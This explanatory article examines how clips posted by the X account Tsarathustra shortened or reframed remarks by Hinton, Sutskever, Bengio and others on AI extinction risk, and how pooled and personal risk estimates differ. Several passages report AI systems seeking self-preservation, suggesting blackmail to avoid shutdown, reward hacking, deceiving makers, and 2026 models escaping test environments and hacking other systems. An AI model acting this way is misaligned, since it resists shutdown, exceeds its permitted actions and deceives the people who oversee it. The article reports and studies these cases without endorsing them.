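# Tsarathustra's clips of researchers and officials on AI extinction risk and safety

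## What is the Tsarathustra account, and how did its AI-risk clips spread?

Tsarathustra (@tsarnick) is an account on X, formerly Twitter, that posts short video excerpts of AI researchers, company executives and public officials. Its subjects include the risks that people lose control of AI, that AI systems deceive their makers, and that AI causes human extinction, as well as what governments should do about these risks. Other people cite and respond to the excerpts. A YouTube video about frightened AI scientists cites three of them as sources for views held by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network researcher who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and a weekly newsletter disputed a fourth.

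The account posts short clips from longer talks, interviews and hearings, and writes a caption above each one. The caption may paraphrase the speaker. For example, in *AI #72*, a July 2024 issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a caption that attributed to Mo Gawdat, a former Google X executive, the claim that the mainstream media hides the truth about AI, which is on course to "end our world as we know it within 4 years". The caption is in the third person and has no quotation marks, so a reader cannot tell which words are Gawdat's and which are Tsarathustra's.

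These four posts date from July to December 2024. Neither Mowshowitz nor the YouTube video gives a follower count for the account.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die. A future in which people survive under machines they cannot overrule would be an existential catastrophe, but not extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Deception is behaviour by an AI system that leads people to false beliefs about what it is doing or aims to do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

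Speakers often estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)". A personal estimate uses only the speaker's own reasoning, while a pooled estimate also gives weight to the views of people who disagree. One person can honestly hold both, even if they are far apart.

### The three Hinton posts

The makers of the YouTube video, "You Have No Idea How Terrified AI Scientists Actually Are", published their references as a document, *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*. It cites Tsarathustra for these statements:

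| Date of post (UTC) | Words under Hinton's name in the source list |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | "I actually think the risk is more than 50% regarding the existential threat" |
| 16 October 2024 | "they will take control and make us irrelevant" |
| 12 December 2024 | Those who call neural networks over-hyped "have been wrong every time", and further progress in AI will keep proving them wrong (partly paraphrased) |

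The dates come from the post numbers, which X generates from the time of posting. Dividing a post number by 2²² (4,194,304) gives the number of milliseconds since 4 November 2010. For the first Hinton post, number 1807642323666551156, the result is 430,975,514,332 milliseconds, or a little over 4,988 days, which dates the post to about 05:08 UTC on 1 July 2024. It was still the evening of 30 June in California.

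The first two posts are about danger. The third is about how fast the technology improves. It relates to risk only indirectly, by making the first two seem more urgent. In the source list, it comes just before a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, that AI systems cannot learn to clear a dinner table.

The quotation marks are somewhat unreliable. The same list quotes a sentence under Elon Musk's name that begins "His probability of an existential catastrophe", which is plainly someone else writing about Musk. The compilers evidently copied the text of posts without separating captions from speech. The third Hinton sentence is rather smooth for something said aloud and could easily be Tsarathustra's summary, while the first sounds more like speech.

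### From a recording to a YouTube audience

Somebody records Hinton speaking at an event or in an interview. Tsarathustra cuts out a passage and posts it on X with a caption. The video makers then cite the post. Their list gives the post's address but no details of the occasion, so anyone checking the words finds the clip first and must search for the full recording unless the post links to it.

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species | Documenting AGI, made the video, which lasts 15 minutes and 46 seconds. A copy of the channel page from late August 2025 lists it as three months old, so it was released in about May 2025. At the time of that copy, the video had about 320,000 views and the channel had 73,400 subscribers. It was a middling success for Spartz, whose video on a scenario of AI takeover in 2027 had reached 2.86 million views. By April 2026 the channel had more than 300,000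 subscribers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

The compilers often cited better sources than clips. For Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, they linked to the exact second of a 2023 Senate hearing, and for Hinton's 2023 interview with CBS they linked to the broadcaster's transcript. But fifteen entries rely on posts on X, including four from an account named AISafetyMemes and three from Tsarathustra. One of the AISafetyMemes entries gives Hinton's view of the time left only secondhand, as reported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

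Even if the Hinton clip is genuine, the conversation around it matters. The list includes the "more than 50%" from Tsarathustra, but it also has a table of estimates by a group it names as Secure Future AI, where Hinton's figure is 10%. The list doesn't explain the difference. The figures might be a personal and a pooled estimate, answers to different questions, or opinions from different years, and only the surrounding conversation can show which. The group's terms make the comparison harder, because it defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and also calls it "existential risk", while the phrase under Hinton's name is "existential threat".

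A worse failure appears further down, in an entry on Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks.) AISafetyMemes gave Legg's view as a 50% chance of AGI within three years, followed by a 5–50% chance of extinction one year later. The entry gave no date, and both estimates read as his current opinion. A different account, @ai_ctrl, had posted the same figures but explained that they referred to a prediction Legg made in 2011, and it used the past tense for the extinction estimate, writing that Legg "thought" this at the time.

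According to the post numbers, the version with the date went up at about 17:40 UTC on 10 January 2025, and the version without it about 82 minutes later. It is unknown whether the second account had seen the first account's post. Spartz's list includes both, with the undated one under the heading "Shane Legg, 2025" and the dated one directly below it. The references of a popular video therefore presented a fourteen-year-old estimate of extinction as new.

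The @ai_ctrl wording is a bit confusing, since it has Legg saying in the present tense that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and then refers this back to 2011. Legg may well have still held the view about timing. The undated caption most clearly misrepresents the extinction range. AISafetyMemes made this mistake, not Tsarathustra, but nothing in the format prevents it. A short clip of someone talking can look recent whatever its age, so viewers depend on the caption for the year.

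### Newsletters and digests

Mowshowitz shares the fear behind such captions, and a recurring theme of the newsletter is that AI will by default kill everyone. *AI #72* nonetheless put the Gawdat post under the words "Things that are not happening." Mowshowitz objected that Gawdat was not discussing existential risk. The talk was about job losses and the balance of power among humans, which Mowshowitz called "mundane concerns".

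The complaint is mainly against Gawdat, and the caption may paraphrase the interview faithfully. "End our world as we know it" could include mass unemployment. But someone scrolling past it on an account that also posts clips of Hinton on the existential threat would probably take it to mean human extinction. The reader who noticed that it meant something else had listened to the clip.

The same issue of the newsletter describes a short excerpt that its speaker later partly corrected. In the clip, posted by someone Mowshowitz does not name, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Gomez replied, "I was really hungover in this interview," and said he had probably not been capable of a compelling argument. He retracted part of his reasoning, about the limits of training on human data, but still concluded that self-improvement reaches a plateau.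 Few speakers issue such corrections, and viewers do not see the correction in the clip itself.

The Gawdat item is a single documented case of this kind of reuse in Mowshowitz's newsletter, and it does not show that Mowshowitz relied on the account. *AI #71* came out in the week of the "more than 50%" post, but its section on audio and video does not mention Hinton's estimate. That section covers a four-hour interview with the researcher Carl Shulman and appearances by Bill Gates, Andrej Karpathy and Amodei.

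Digests of AI posts on X were another possible channel. AI News' *Gemma 2 tops /r/LocalLlama vibe check* (2024), the issue for 17 July, drew on 384 Twitter accounts, 7 Reddit forums and 29 Discord servers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the recaps. Tsarathustra is not among the twelve accounts whose posts appear in the recap of X. Those posts announce a new education company, compare model architectures and explain how to parse tables. A single issue is weak evidence, but its contents suggest an audience of engineers who would have had limited use for a clip about human extinction.

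The Spartz video is therefore the only well-documented route to a large audience. The British campaign group ControlAI found that who carries a message greatly affects its reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million.

### Persuasion and its critics

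Videos of this type have critics among people who take AI risk seriously. On a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, a commenter criticized a comparable production, a 16-minute film with Hinton, Russell and the voice of Stephen Fry, as misleading and built to lead viewers to one conclusion. The film presented a 70% chance of extinction as the verdict of two chatbots, after what looked like deliberate prompting for blunt and scary answers. It also told viewers that AI deception can be undetectable, citing an Anthropic experiment, but left out later work in which simple probes of a model's internal activity detected the deception. Much of the footage seemed chosen to frighten. The commenter objected most to what they saw as the forum's double standard, saying its members would have criticized a film equally slanted towards the opposite conclusion but had only praised this one.

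Other readers were kinder. One thought the script had surprisingly few outright errors for its genre. The only one they named was the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise not to work with militaries, when the company had only changed its terms of service. Another called the script the best introduction for lay people they knew of. The critical commenter granted that public communication has to trade some accuracy for appeal, and admitted that their own more careful text had not spread widely.

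That criticism concerned a different film and applies to Spartz only in part. To Spartz's credit, the published source list lets anyone catch the Legg error. But Spartz has the same incentive to choose the frightening version. Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that a video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown, had flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Spartz learned from this which details attract viewers, and anyone choosing thirty seconds from an hour of Hinton learns the same from the view counts.

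### Reuse and changed minds

All of this is evidence that people reused the clips. Evidence that the clips changed anyone's opinion is missing.

The nearest thing to a measurement is an attempt to rank AI-safety channels on YouTube by value for money. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, proposed a unit that they named the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

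views × video length × share watched × Q<sub>a</sub> × Q<sub>f</sub> × Q<sub>m</sub>

The last three factors are scores for audience quality, how well the message comes across and how much it matters, and how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. Dividing by cost gives a figure per dollar. Spartz's channel ranked near the top, with total costs of about $200,000, including a year of Spartz's own time.

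Spartz told Abramovitch that viewers watch 30 to 35% of a typical video. The video that cites Tsarathustra runs nearly 16 minutes and has 320,000 views. At that rate, people would have watched a little over five minutes per view, or about 1.7 million minutes in total. Nobody has published how many of them were still watching when Hinton came up, or what they thought of that part.

Clips did badly in the ranking. One creator who posts short excerpts got overall quality scores of 0.1 for TikTok and 0.2 for YouTube, and objected. Abramovitch replied that posting pieces of other people's podcasts "just doesn't do a great job of getting a message across", a judgement based on watching a lot of the material without testing viewers' responses. The numbers are uncertain in other ways too. The creator corrected the viewing time and cost of the short videos, which raised their result from 18 to 389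 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar without any change to the quality scores. Abramovitch still disputed the cost because it left out unpaid work.

More careful counting would not fix the ranking's main problem, which is that viewing time doesn't show what effect a video had. Martin Percy commented on the ranking that YouTube "offers zero data on learning effectiveness", so nobody can tell whether viewers understood, updated their beliefs or behaved differently. A longer response, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, calls viewing time the wrong proxy for anyone who wants people to act. Abramovitch heard from three people who work in AI safety because of videos, but those were explainers by Robert Miles. Miles spends whole videos on a single argument, while a Tsarathustra post gives viewers a caption and an excerpt to learn from.

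Surveys of the wider public don't fill the gap either. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which people ranked existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The low ranking gives little sign that clips of Hinton have persuaded the public, though it could stay the same even if every worry grew. Isolating the effect of one account would require asking people for their estimates of the risk before and after they watched its clips.

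## What did Geoffrey Hinton say at fuller length?

Hinton's "more than 50%" almost certainly comes from a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR put the recording on YouTube on 27 June 2024, four days before Tsarathustra posted the clip, and the wording is nearly identical. About 38 minutes in, Hinton says he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%, but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He gives 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that takes into account "the opinions of everybody I know". He adds that we have a good chance of surviving and had better think very hard about how.

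According to *Geoffrey Hinton on the Past, Present, and Future of AI* (McAleese, 2024), Hinton discussed how likely AI is to cause human extinction and pointed out that experts disagree widely. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, thinks the risk is close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that number as "an insane degree of confidence".

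McAleese also quotes Hinton's explanation of the 50% figure from the session. Hinton called himself "slightly depressive" and said 50% is a good number because "we haven't got a clue". He lowers it to 10–20% because other people think they do have some clue.

This makes the 50% weaker evidence than it sounds. It is what you get by giving equal odds to two possible outcomes, disaster and no disaster, because you have no reason to favour either. Hinton didn't derive it from a model of how AI systems behave. Philosophers call this equal-odds rule the principle of indifference, and its weakness is that the answer depends on how you divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are instead extinction, survival under machines that people cannot overrule, and survival with people in charge, the same rule gives 33% for extinction and 67% for an existential catastrophe. Still, "more than 50%" goes a little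 beyond having no clue, and Hinton does have reasons for leaning towards pessimism.

### Was the second half cut?

The source list for Spartz's video quotes only the first half of the statement. It doesn't give the clip's length, so it would be unfair to accuse Tsarathustra of cutting the rest. The clip may have included the 10–20% figure, and the video's makers may have copied only the more striking half.

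The website of Yudkowsky's book also prints the "more than 50 percent" sentence, which it correctly labels a personal estimate, and leaves out the pooled estimate. Whoever wrote the page had seen more than a clip, because its footnote about the 99.999% corrects something Hinton says earlier in the video.

Something similar had happened to Hinton in 2023, when an interviewer asked about AI wiping out humanity and "not inconceivable" became the famous part of his answer. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* includes what he said next, which gives the reason for his worry. Hinton said that if we are sensible, we will try to develop AI so that it doesn't wipe out humanity, but he was worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

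### Personal and pooled estimates

Suppose four researchers put the risk at 50%, 20%, 5% and 1%. The simplest way to pool their views is to take the mean, which is 19%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds instead. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so here they are 1, 1/4, 1/19 and 1/99. The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product:

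1 × 1/4 × 1/19 × 1/99 = 1/7,524, and the fourth root of that is about 1/9.3

Odds of 1 to 9.3 equal a probability of 1/10.3, or just under 10%. The researcher who said 50% can therefore say both "I think it's 50%" and "taking us all together, it's 10 to 19%" without contradiction.

I chose those numbers to land near Hinton's range, and Hinton has never described using a formula.

The result also depends on who is in the group, which in Hinton's sentence is "everybody I know." If a fifth researcher about as confident as Yudkowsky, at 99%, is added, the mean rises to 35% and the odds method gives about 30%.

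There is a good case for quoting Hinton's personal figure, because we can see from it what his own reasoning adds. A journalist who averages ten pooled estimates counts LeCun's scepticism many times. Pooling can also hide a change of mind, because Hinton could grow more worried while his colleagues grow calmer, and his public number would stay the same.

If there were room for only one number, I would use the pooled figure, because Hinton endorses it and has chosen to give it in public. Anyone who thinks their colleagues are about as well informed as they are should also expect the pooled figure to be more accurate. I would never quote the 50% without its label, since Hinton says in the same passage that he avoids giving it.

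People outside the field can misread even a well-labelled number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that in an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Hinton's "we haven't got a clue, so 50%" is an extreme case of that shorthand.

### Did Hinton shorten the odds in December 2024?

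On 27 December 2024, Hinton told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. The former chancellor Sajid Javid guest edited the programme, and BBC Radio 4's *Sir Sajid Javid guest edits Today* lists AI as the key theme. Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years* (2024) reported that Hinton had "shortened the odds", raising his earlier prediction of 10% to as much as 20%. A Common Dreams report, republished by the Consumers' Association of Penang as *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, also said Hinton believed the chances were growing.

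The METR recording shows that the range was six months old. An earlier figure of 10% also circulated, and Spartz's source list includes it under 2023, so Hinton may have raised his estimate, but if so, he had done it by June 2024. Neither report quotes him as saying that the number had gone up. Both quote him as saying that the technology was developing "much faster" than he had expected, and the reporters may have combined this with the older 10% to make a story about rising risk.

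The range has hardly moved since. In August 2026, Egan's *Godfather of AI* for CNN still attributed 10–20% to Hinton, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. The estimate probably doesn't track events very closely, since it stayed the same through all this. Hinton himself says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

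### Extinction or takeover, and by when?

Hinton gives nearly the same probability for different events. On the BBC, the event was extinction within 30 years. In a 2025 CBS interview, TechSpot reports, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems "will take over", with no deadline. According to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he described the event in that interview as machines getting much smarter than us and taking control away from us. In a podcast transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he gave a 10–20% chance that "they'll wipe us out".

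The most precise version of Hinton's estimate comes from an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Thompson suggested a 20% chance of catastrophe in the next 20 years, and Hinton replied "more or less". They then agreed that this meant a 20% chance of AI killing everyone, rather than a certainty of it killing a fifth of us. The transcript wrongly attributes several of Hinton's answers to Thompson.

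These figures cannot all be exact. Machines could take over and leave people alive, so takeover should be at least as likely as extinction by takeover, and a risk over 30 years should be at least as high as the same risk over 20. Hinton seems to be giving one rough estimate for several related questions.

Another 50% figure adds to the confusion. Two weeks before the METR session, BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported a figure for AI becoming smarter than people, not for AI destroying them. McAleese gives this estimate as a 50% chance within 20 years. If the METR figure means the risk once superintelligence exists, multiplying the two gives about 25% over 20 years, before any allowance for other people's views. That is already close to the 20% Hinton accepted from Thompson. It is unclear whether he reasons this way, but much of the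 gap between his numbers could come from differences in the question rather than from allowing for other people's views.

### The other two posts

The October 2024 post, "they will take control and make us irrelevant", is harder to trace to a recording. The quotation starts in lower case, so it is probably the end of a longer sentence, which may have begun with "if", as Hinton's warnings usually do. McAleese quotes him saying that if AI systems get very smart and acquire any notion of self-preservation, "they may decide they're more important than us". In the podcast, he talks about the idea that AI would one day get smarter than us and that we would "maybe" become irrelevant. Hinton may have said "will" without any condition, or the caption may have left out the condition and turned his warning into a prediction.

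The post went up eight days after Hinton won the Nobel Prize. In a telephone interview the day he won, he talked about the pressing need for safety research and hoped the award might make people take his fears more seriously, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

The December 2024 post about people who call neural networks over-hyped may be a paraphrase, but the opinion is certainly Hinton's. McAleese says that Hinton's PhD supervisor advised him to drop neural networks for the sake of his career, and that mainstream researchers thought it ridiculous that a large network could learn from data with no built-in knowledge. Hinton explains that the computers of the 1980s were too slow and the datasets too small.

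"Wrong every time" is too strong. Neural networks did work poorly in the 1980s, so sceptics were right about the results of the day, even though they were wrong about what would follow. Anyone who called Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists over-hyped was also right. He predicted that AI would largely replace them within five years, and he told Thompson that he had been wrong by about a factor of three, partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

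### Why Hinton expects AI to seek control

The argument behind the clips starts with subgoals, which an AI agent has to create to be useful for large tasks. To get from Switzerland to North America, for example, you first need to get to an airport. Hinton told Thompson that more power helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent will work out that it should get some. It will also work out that it needs to survive, since it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. Hinton said the agent would figure this out rather than have it as an instinct.

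His second reason is that digital systems can share what they learn. Many copies of one neural network can process different data at the same time. Each copy calculates how its connection strengths should change, and the copies average these changes, so each one benefits from what the others learned. People have to share knowledge through language, which is much slower. McAleese puts the rates at a few bytes per second for people and gigabytes per second for digital systems. Hinton came to this view in early 2023, and it changed his mind about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

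Competition could make matters worse. If AI systems copy themselves, those that grab the most resources will spread, and Hinton expects them to start "behaving like chimpanzees", even if their makers intended them to be kind.

The evidence for all this was thin for a long time, and Hinton himself said, in remarks that McAleese quotes, that "at present it's all just theorizing". By July 2025 he was citing blackmail by a language model, without mentioning that it happened in an experiment. The escapes of 2026 did damage outside the lab, and Hinton called them "somewhat scary". Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularize the term AGI, told Egan that the models were amoral rather than evil and were "just trying to complete their goals". That fits Hinton's argument, which never depended on malice. These incidents are still far from a takeover, and according to the 2026 International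 AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control.

### Regulation, benefits and maternal instincts

Hinton told METR that stopping AI development might be the rational choice for humanity, but that there is no chance of it happening because countries and companies compete and AI has too many good uses. He contrasted AI with the atomic bomb, which was good for only one thing. He said in the podcast that AI will be "magnificent in healthcare and education" and will help almost any industry that has data to use.

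He therefore wants more safety research, and wants governments to require it, because he doubts that companies seeking profit will do enough on their own. McAleese reports that Hinton once suggested companies spend 10% of their resources on safety. By the CBS interview in 2025, according to TechSpot, he was suggesting about a third of their computing power. He particularly wants companies to run experiments on how AI systems try to escape control while they are still less intelligent than people. He also wants firms that make biological sequences to order to check that they aren't producing something dangerous.

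Hinton is disappointed with existing law. The European Union's rules exempt military uses, which he takes as a sign that governments will regulate companies and people but not themselves. However, he thinks rivals could cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, since neither the United States nor China wants to lose control to machines. He compares this to how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on avoiding nuclear war.

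In 2024, Hinton described a good outcome as one in which everyone has an executive assistant who is far smarter than they are, has no ego and is happy to work for "a very dumb CEO". In 2025, he compared a good outcome to a family instead. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* reports that he now believes the safest path is to design superintelligent systems to care about humans.

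The idea grew out of one of his own arguments for pessimism. On the BBC in December 2024, he said that almost the only case he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He now proposes designing AI around this exception. But Hinton also said on the BBC that evolution "put a lot of work into" that arrangement, and he has not explained how engineers would reproduce it. In August 2026 he told reporters that we have to figure out how to make AI systems care about us more than they care about themselves, and that we might manage it "because we're still in control".

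### LeCun's objection

LeCun doubts both that AI will be powerful enough to take over and that it would want to. Thompson had interviewed him the day before and relayed his reasons to Hinton. LeCun thinks current systems have no model of the world, learn mostly from text and cannot plan. He also thinks they would turn against people only if somebody designed bad intentions into them. LeCun, who has since founded AMI Labs, told Axios that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

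Hinton replied that AI is improving on all of those fronts. Thompson challenged him with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers in which AI models that reason step by step failed as logic problems got harder. Hinton answered that people also give up on problems that are far too hard for them, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason at all. Thompson then asked whether a system that gives up on very hard problems could do great harm. Hinton said it depends how smart these systems get, because those problems may not be hard for a much smarter one.

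Later events support Hinton on this point. Thompson reported LeCun as saying that little could go wrong with large language models as they were then built, but a year later such models were breaking into other organizations' computers.

The disagreement about motives is less settled. Hinton's argument about subgoals explains how a system could come to seek power without anyone designing it to, but it doesn't show that builders can't make obedience come first, as Hinton takes LeCun to believe they will. Hinton's own proposal makes a similar assumption, that builders can make a machine care more about people than about itself. He prefers care to obedience because he thinks we won't be able to keep control by outthinking something smarter than us, whereas a mother looks after her baby without having to take its orders. Both men think the outcome depends on what we build into these systems, but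 LeCun considers this ordinary engineering, while Hinton thinks nobody yet knows how to do it.

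## What did Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and public officials say at fuller length?

The only posts with a documented link to Tsarathustra show Hinton and Gawdat. Widely shared excerpts of Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Joe Biden have no such link, though the account may well have posted some of them. The people known to have shortened these speakers' words are headline writers, a podcaster and another YouTuber.

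### Sutskever at NeurIPS

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then started the company Safe Superintelligence. On 13 December 2024 he spoke in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. His most widely quoted line was that the more a system reasons, "the more unpredictable it becomes". A typical headline, in Computing, was *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

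Sutskever gave the talk at a conference that was honouring a paper he had co-written ten years earlier, on training neural networks to turn one sequence, such as an English sentence, into another, such as its French translation. *An observation on self-play* describes the talk as a short keynote that shed little light on his current work. Much of it concerned pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Sutskever argued that this stage "as we know it" will end, because computing power keeps growing while the supply of data from the internet doesn't. He turned to superintelligence only after that, saying that it "obviously" awaits, according to The Star's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024).

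In the passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, Sutskever says that deep learning has so far mostly copied human intuition, or what the brain does in about a tenth of a second. The results are predictable because people share those intuitions. A system that reasons works through intermediate steps and can reach conclusions far from anyone's first impression. If it considers ten options at each of six steps, it has a million sequences to choose from, and a person checking its work can follow only a handful. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol.

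He also compared future AI to chess programs. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* quotes him as saying that "the really good ones are unpredictable to the best human chess players". This is true, but it's less alarming than it sounds, because a chess program's goal is fixed and known. People can't reliably predict a strong program's next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program, but they can predict that it will win.

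An argument from "unpredictable" to "dangerous" also needs the premise that people don't know what the system is aiming at, or can't control it. Sutskever left the audience to imagine the problems. He had been more explicit in a short film released in November 2023, where he said that natural selection could favour AI systems that put their own survival first. He compared their likely attitude towards us to ours towards animals, which we are fond of but don't ask for permission before building a highway.

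### Self-awareness and rights

Wes Roth, a YouTuber, published the talk as "Superintelligence is Self Aware, Unpredictable and Highly Agentic". The present tense makes the title sound like a finding about something that already exists. In CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence*, Sutskever says future systems will have abilities that include understanding things from limited data, and adds, "I'm not saying how by the way, and I'm not saying when".

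Sutskever adds self-awareness to the list "because why not", and says it's useful since each of us is part of our own model of the world. In this sense, a system is self-aware if its model of the world includes itself, much as a delivery robot needs to know how wide it is. That doesn't require feelings. Many people who heard "self-aware" in a short clip would have thought of consciousness, which is a much bigger claim.

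Sutskever was even more tentative about rights. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes superintelligent AI will be ‘unpredictable’* reports him as saying that it would not be a bad result if AIs only wanted to coexist with us and to have rights. He was answering an audience question, and he said he hesitated to comment because everything was so unpredictable. He firmly predicted that AI will reason and act with much more independence, gave a one-line argument for self-awareness, and speculated about rights. Separate clips of the three remarks would make him seem equally sure of each.

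### A year later, with Dwarkesh Patel

Sutskever gave a much longer account of the danger in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This time he gave a timeline: he expected a system that can learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. He also thought that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that nobody yet knows how to build such a system. This is compatible with "obviously", since he can be sure of an outcome without knowing how to achieve it, but someone who had seen only the NeurIPS excerpt would hardly guess that he had these doubts. The models have kept improving in the year since, with no clear sign of petering out.

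He described superintelligence to Patel as a fast learner that doesn't start out knowing every job. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that many copies could learn different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which is also one of Hinton's reasons for worry. One model could then do every job in the economy, even if it never improved its own code.

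Sutskever said "the whole problem is the power" of AI. To prepare for it, he now put more weight than before on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because he thought even most people who work on AI cannot imagine a very powerful system and need to be shown one. He predicted that once AI started to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors would cooperate, and governments and the public would want to act. He hedged about whether this would change his own company's plans.

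Sutskever proposed to approach alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, by building AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, "because the AI itself will be sentient". People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which may be why we feel some empathy for animals. A sentient AI might come to care about us in a similar way. This argument goes well beyond the self-awareness he discussed in the NeurIPS talk because it depends on AI having feelings, and he gave no evidence that it will.

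Patel objected that there will eventually be trillions of AIs. If they are sentient, he said, humans will be a tiny fraction of sentient life, and an AI that cares about all of it equally might not put humans first. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to use, and said that capping the power of the strongest systems would also help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He said even a sensible goal could turn out badly if a sufficiently powerful system pursued it single-mindedly.

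He was more tentative about the long run. If everyone has an AI that earns money for them, argues for them in politics and sends them a short report, people stop taking part in their own affairs. His solution was for people to become part AI through brain implants, so that they understand whatever the AI understands. He said twice that he didn't like it, but a clip of the proposal could easily omit both disclaimers.

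### Bengio and the dice

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is the source of the phrase "playing dice with humanity's future". Many people came across it in the title of an episode of the podcast Obsolete, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. The journalist Garrison Lovely recorded the interview in autumn 2023.

But in the transcript, Bengio is answering a question from Lovely about Larry Page, not talking about AI labs. Page, the Google co-founder, reportedly called arguments against building superintelligence "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favour of our own species. Bengio replied that this view gave him the creeps. He thought governments should criminalize attempts to build AI systems that could overpower us and "have their own self interest by design", just as they criminalize human cloning.

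Lovely then asked about the companies. Bengio said that many people there were well aware of the danger and were betting that they could build machines that are both safe and very powerful. He said the bet "might be reasonable" but needed care. The episode title therefore takes what Bengio had said about people who would welcome independent machines and applies it to the labs. The title has some basis, because he later describes a "dangerous race between companies", but gambling on keeping control of AI is different from not wanting humans to have control.

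Bengio divides the problem into a technical part and a social part. The technical part is how to build a machine that does what we want. He assumed this would be easy until he read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. In the winter of 2023, progress in language models led him to cut his estimate of the time left from 20–100 years to 5–20. The social part is that even if someone finds a safe method, others may not use it. The line about dice refers to this part. Bengio says you don't need a complicated theory about machines developing unwanted goals if some people want to give them such goals on purpose.

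The cost of safety work makes the social part harder. Bengio told Lovely that safety accounts for about 97% of the cost of designing a drug. At that ratio, a competitor who skipped the safety work would spend about 3% as much. Drug companies do the work anyway because the law requires it, and he wants similar laws for AI.

### Deception and self-preservation

In 2023, Bengio said that researchers had already shown AI systems lying, but that the systems were probably not very good at it yet. He traced the danger to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate people, who sometimes deceive others to get what they want. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the system is rewarded for answers that people approve of. He thought this stage could be worse, because the system may find ways to get the reward without giving good answers, a problem known as reward hacking. For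 example, it could take control of the keyboard on which people are "saying ‘yes, this is good.’"

By autumn 2025 Bengio was speaking about self-preservation. TechBriefly (2025) quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that if we built machines far smarter than us with "their own preservation goals", they would be dangerous, like a competitor to humanity. Futurism's headline, *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*, omits that condition, and the caption under the article's illustration attributes to Bengio the claim that building machines smarter than us will ultimately end humanity. He didn't say that, and if he believed it, it would make little sense for him to run an organization that tries to build safe ones.

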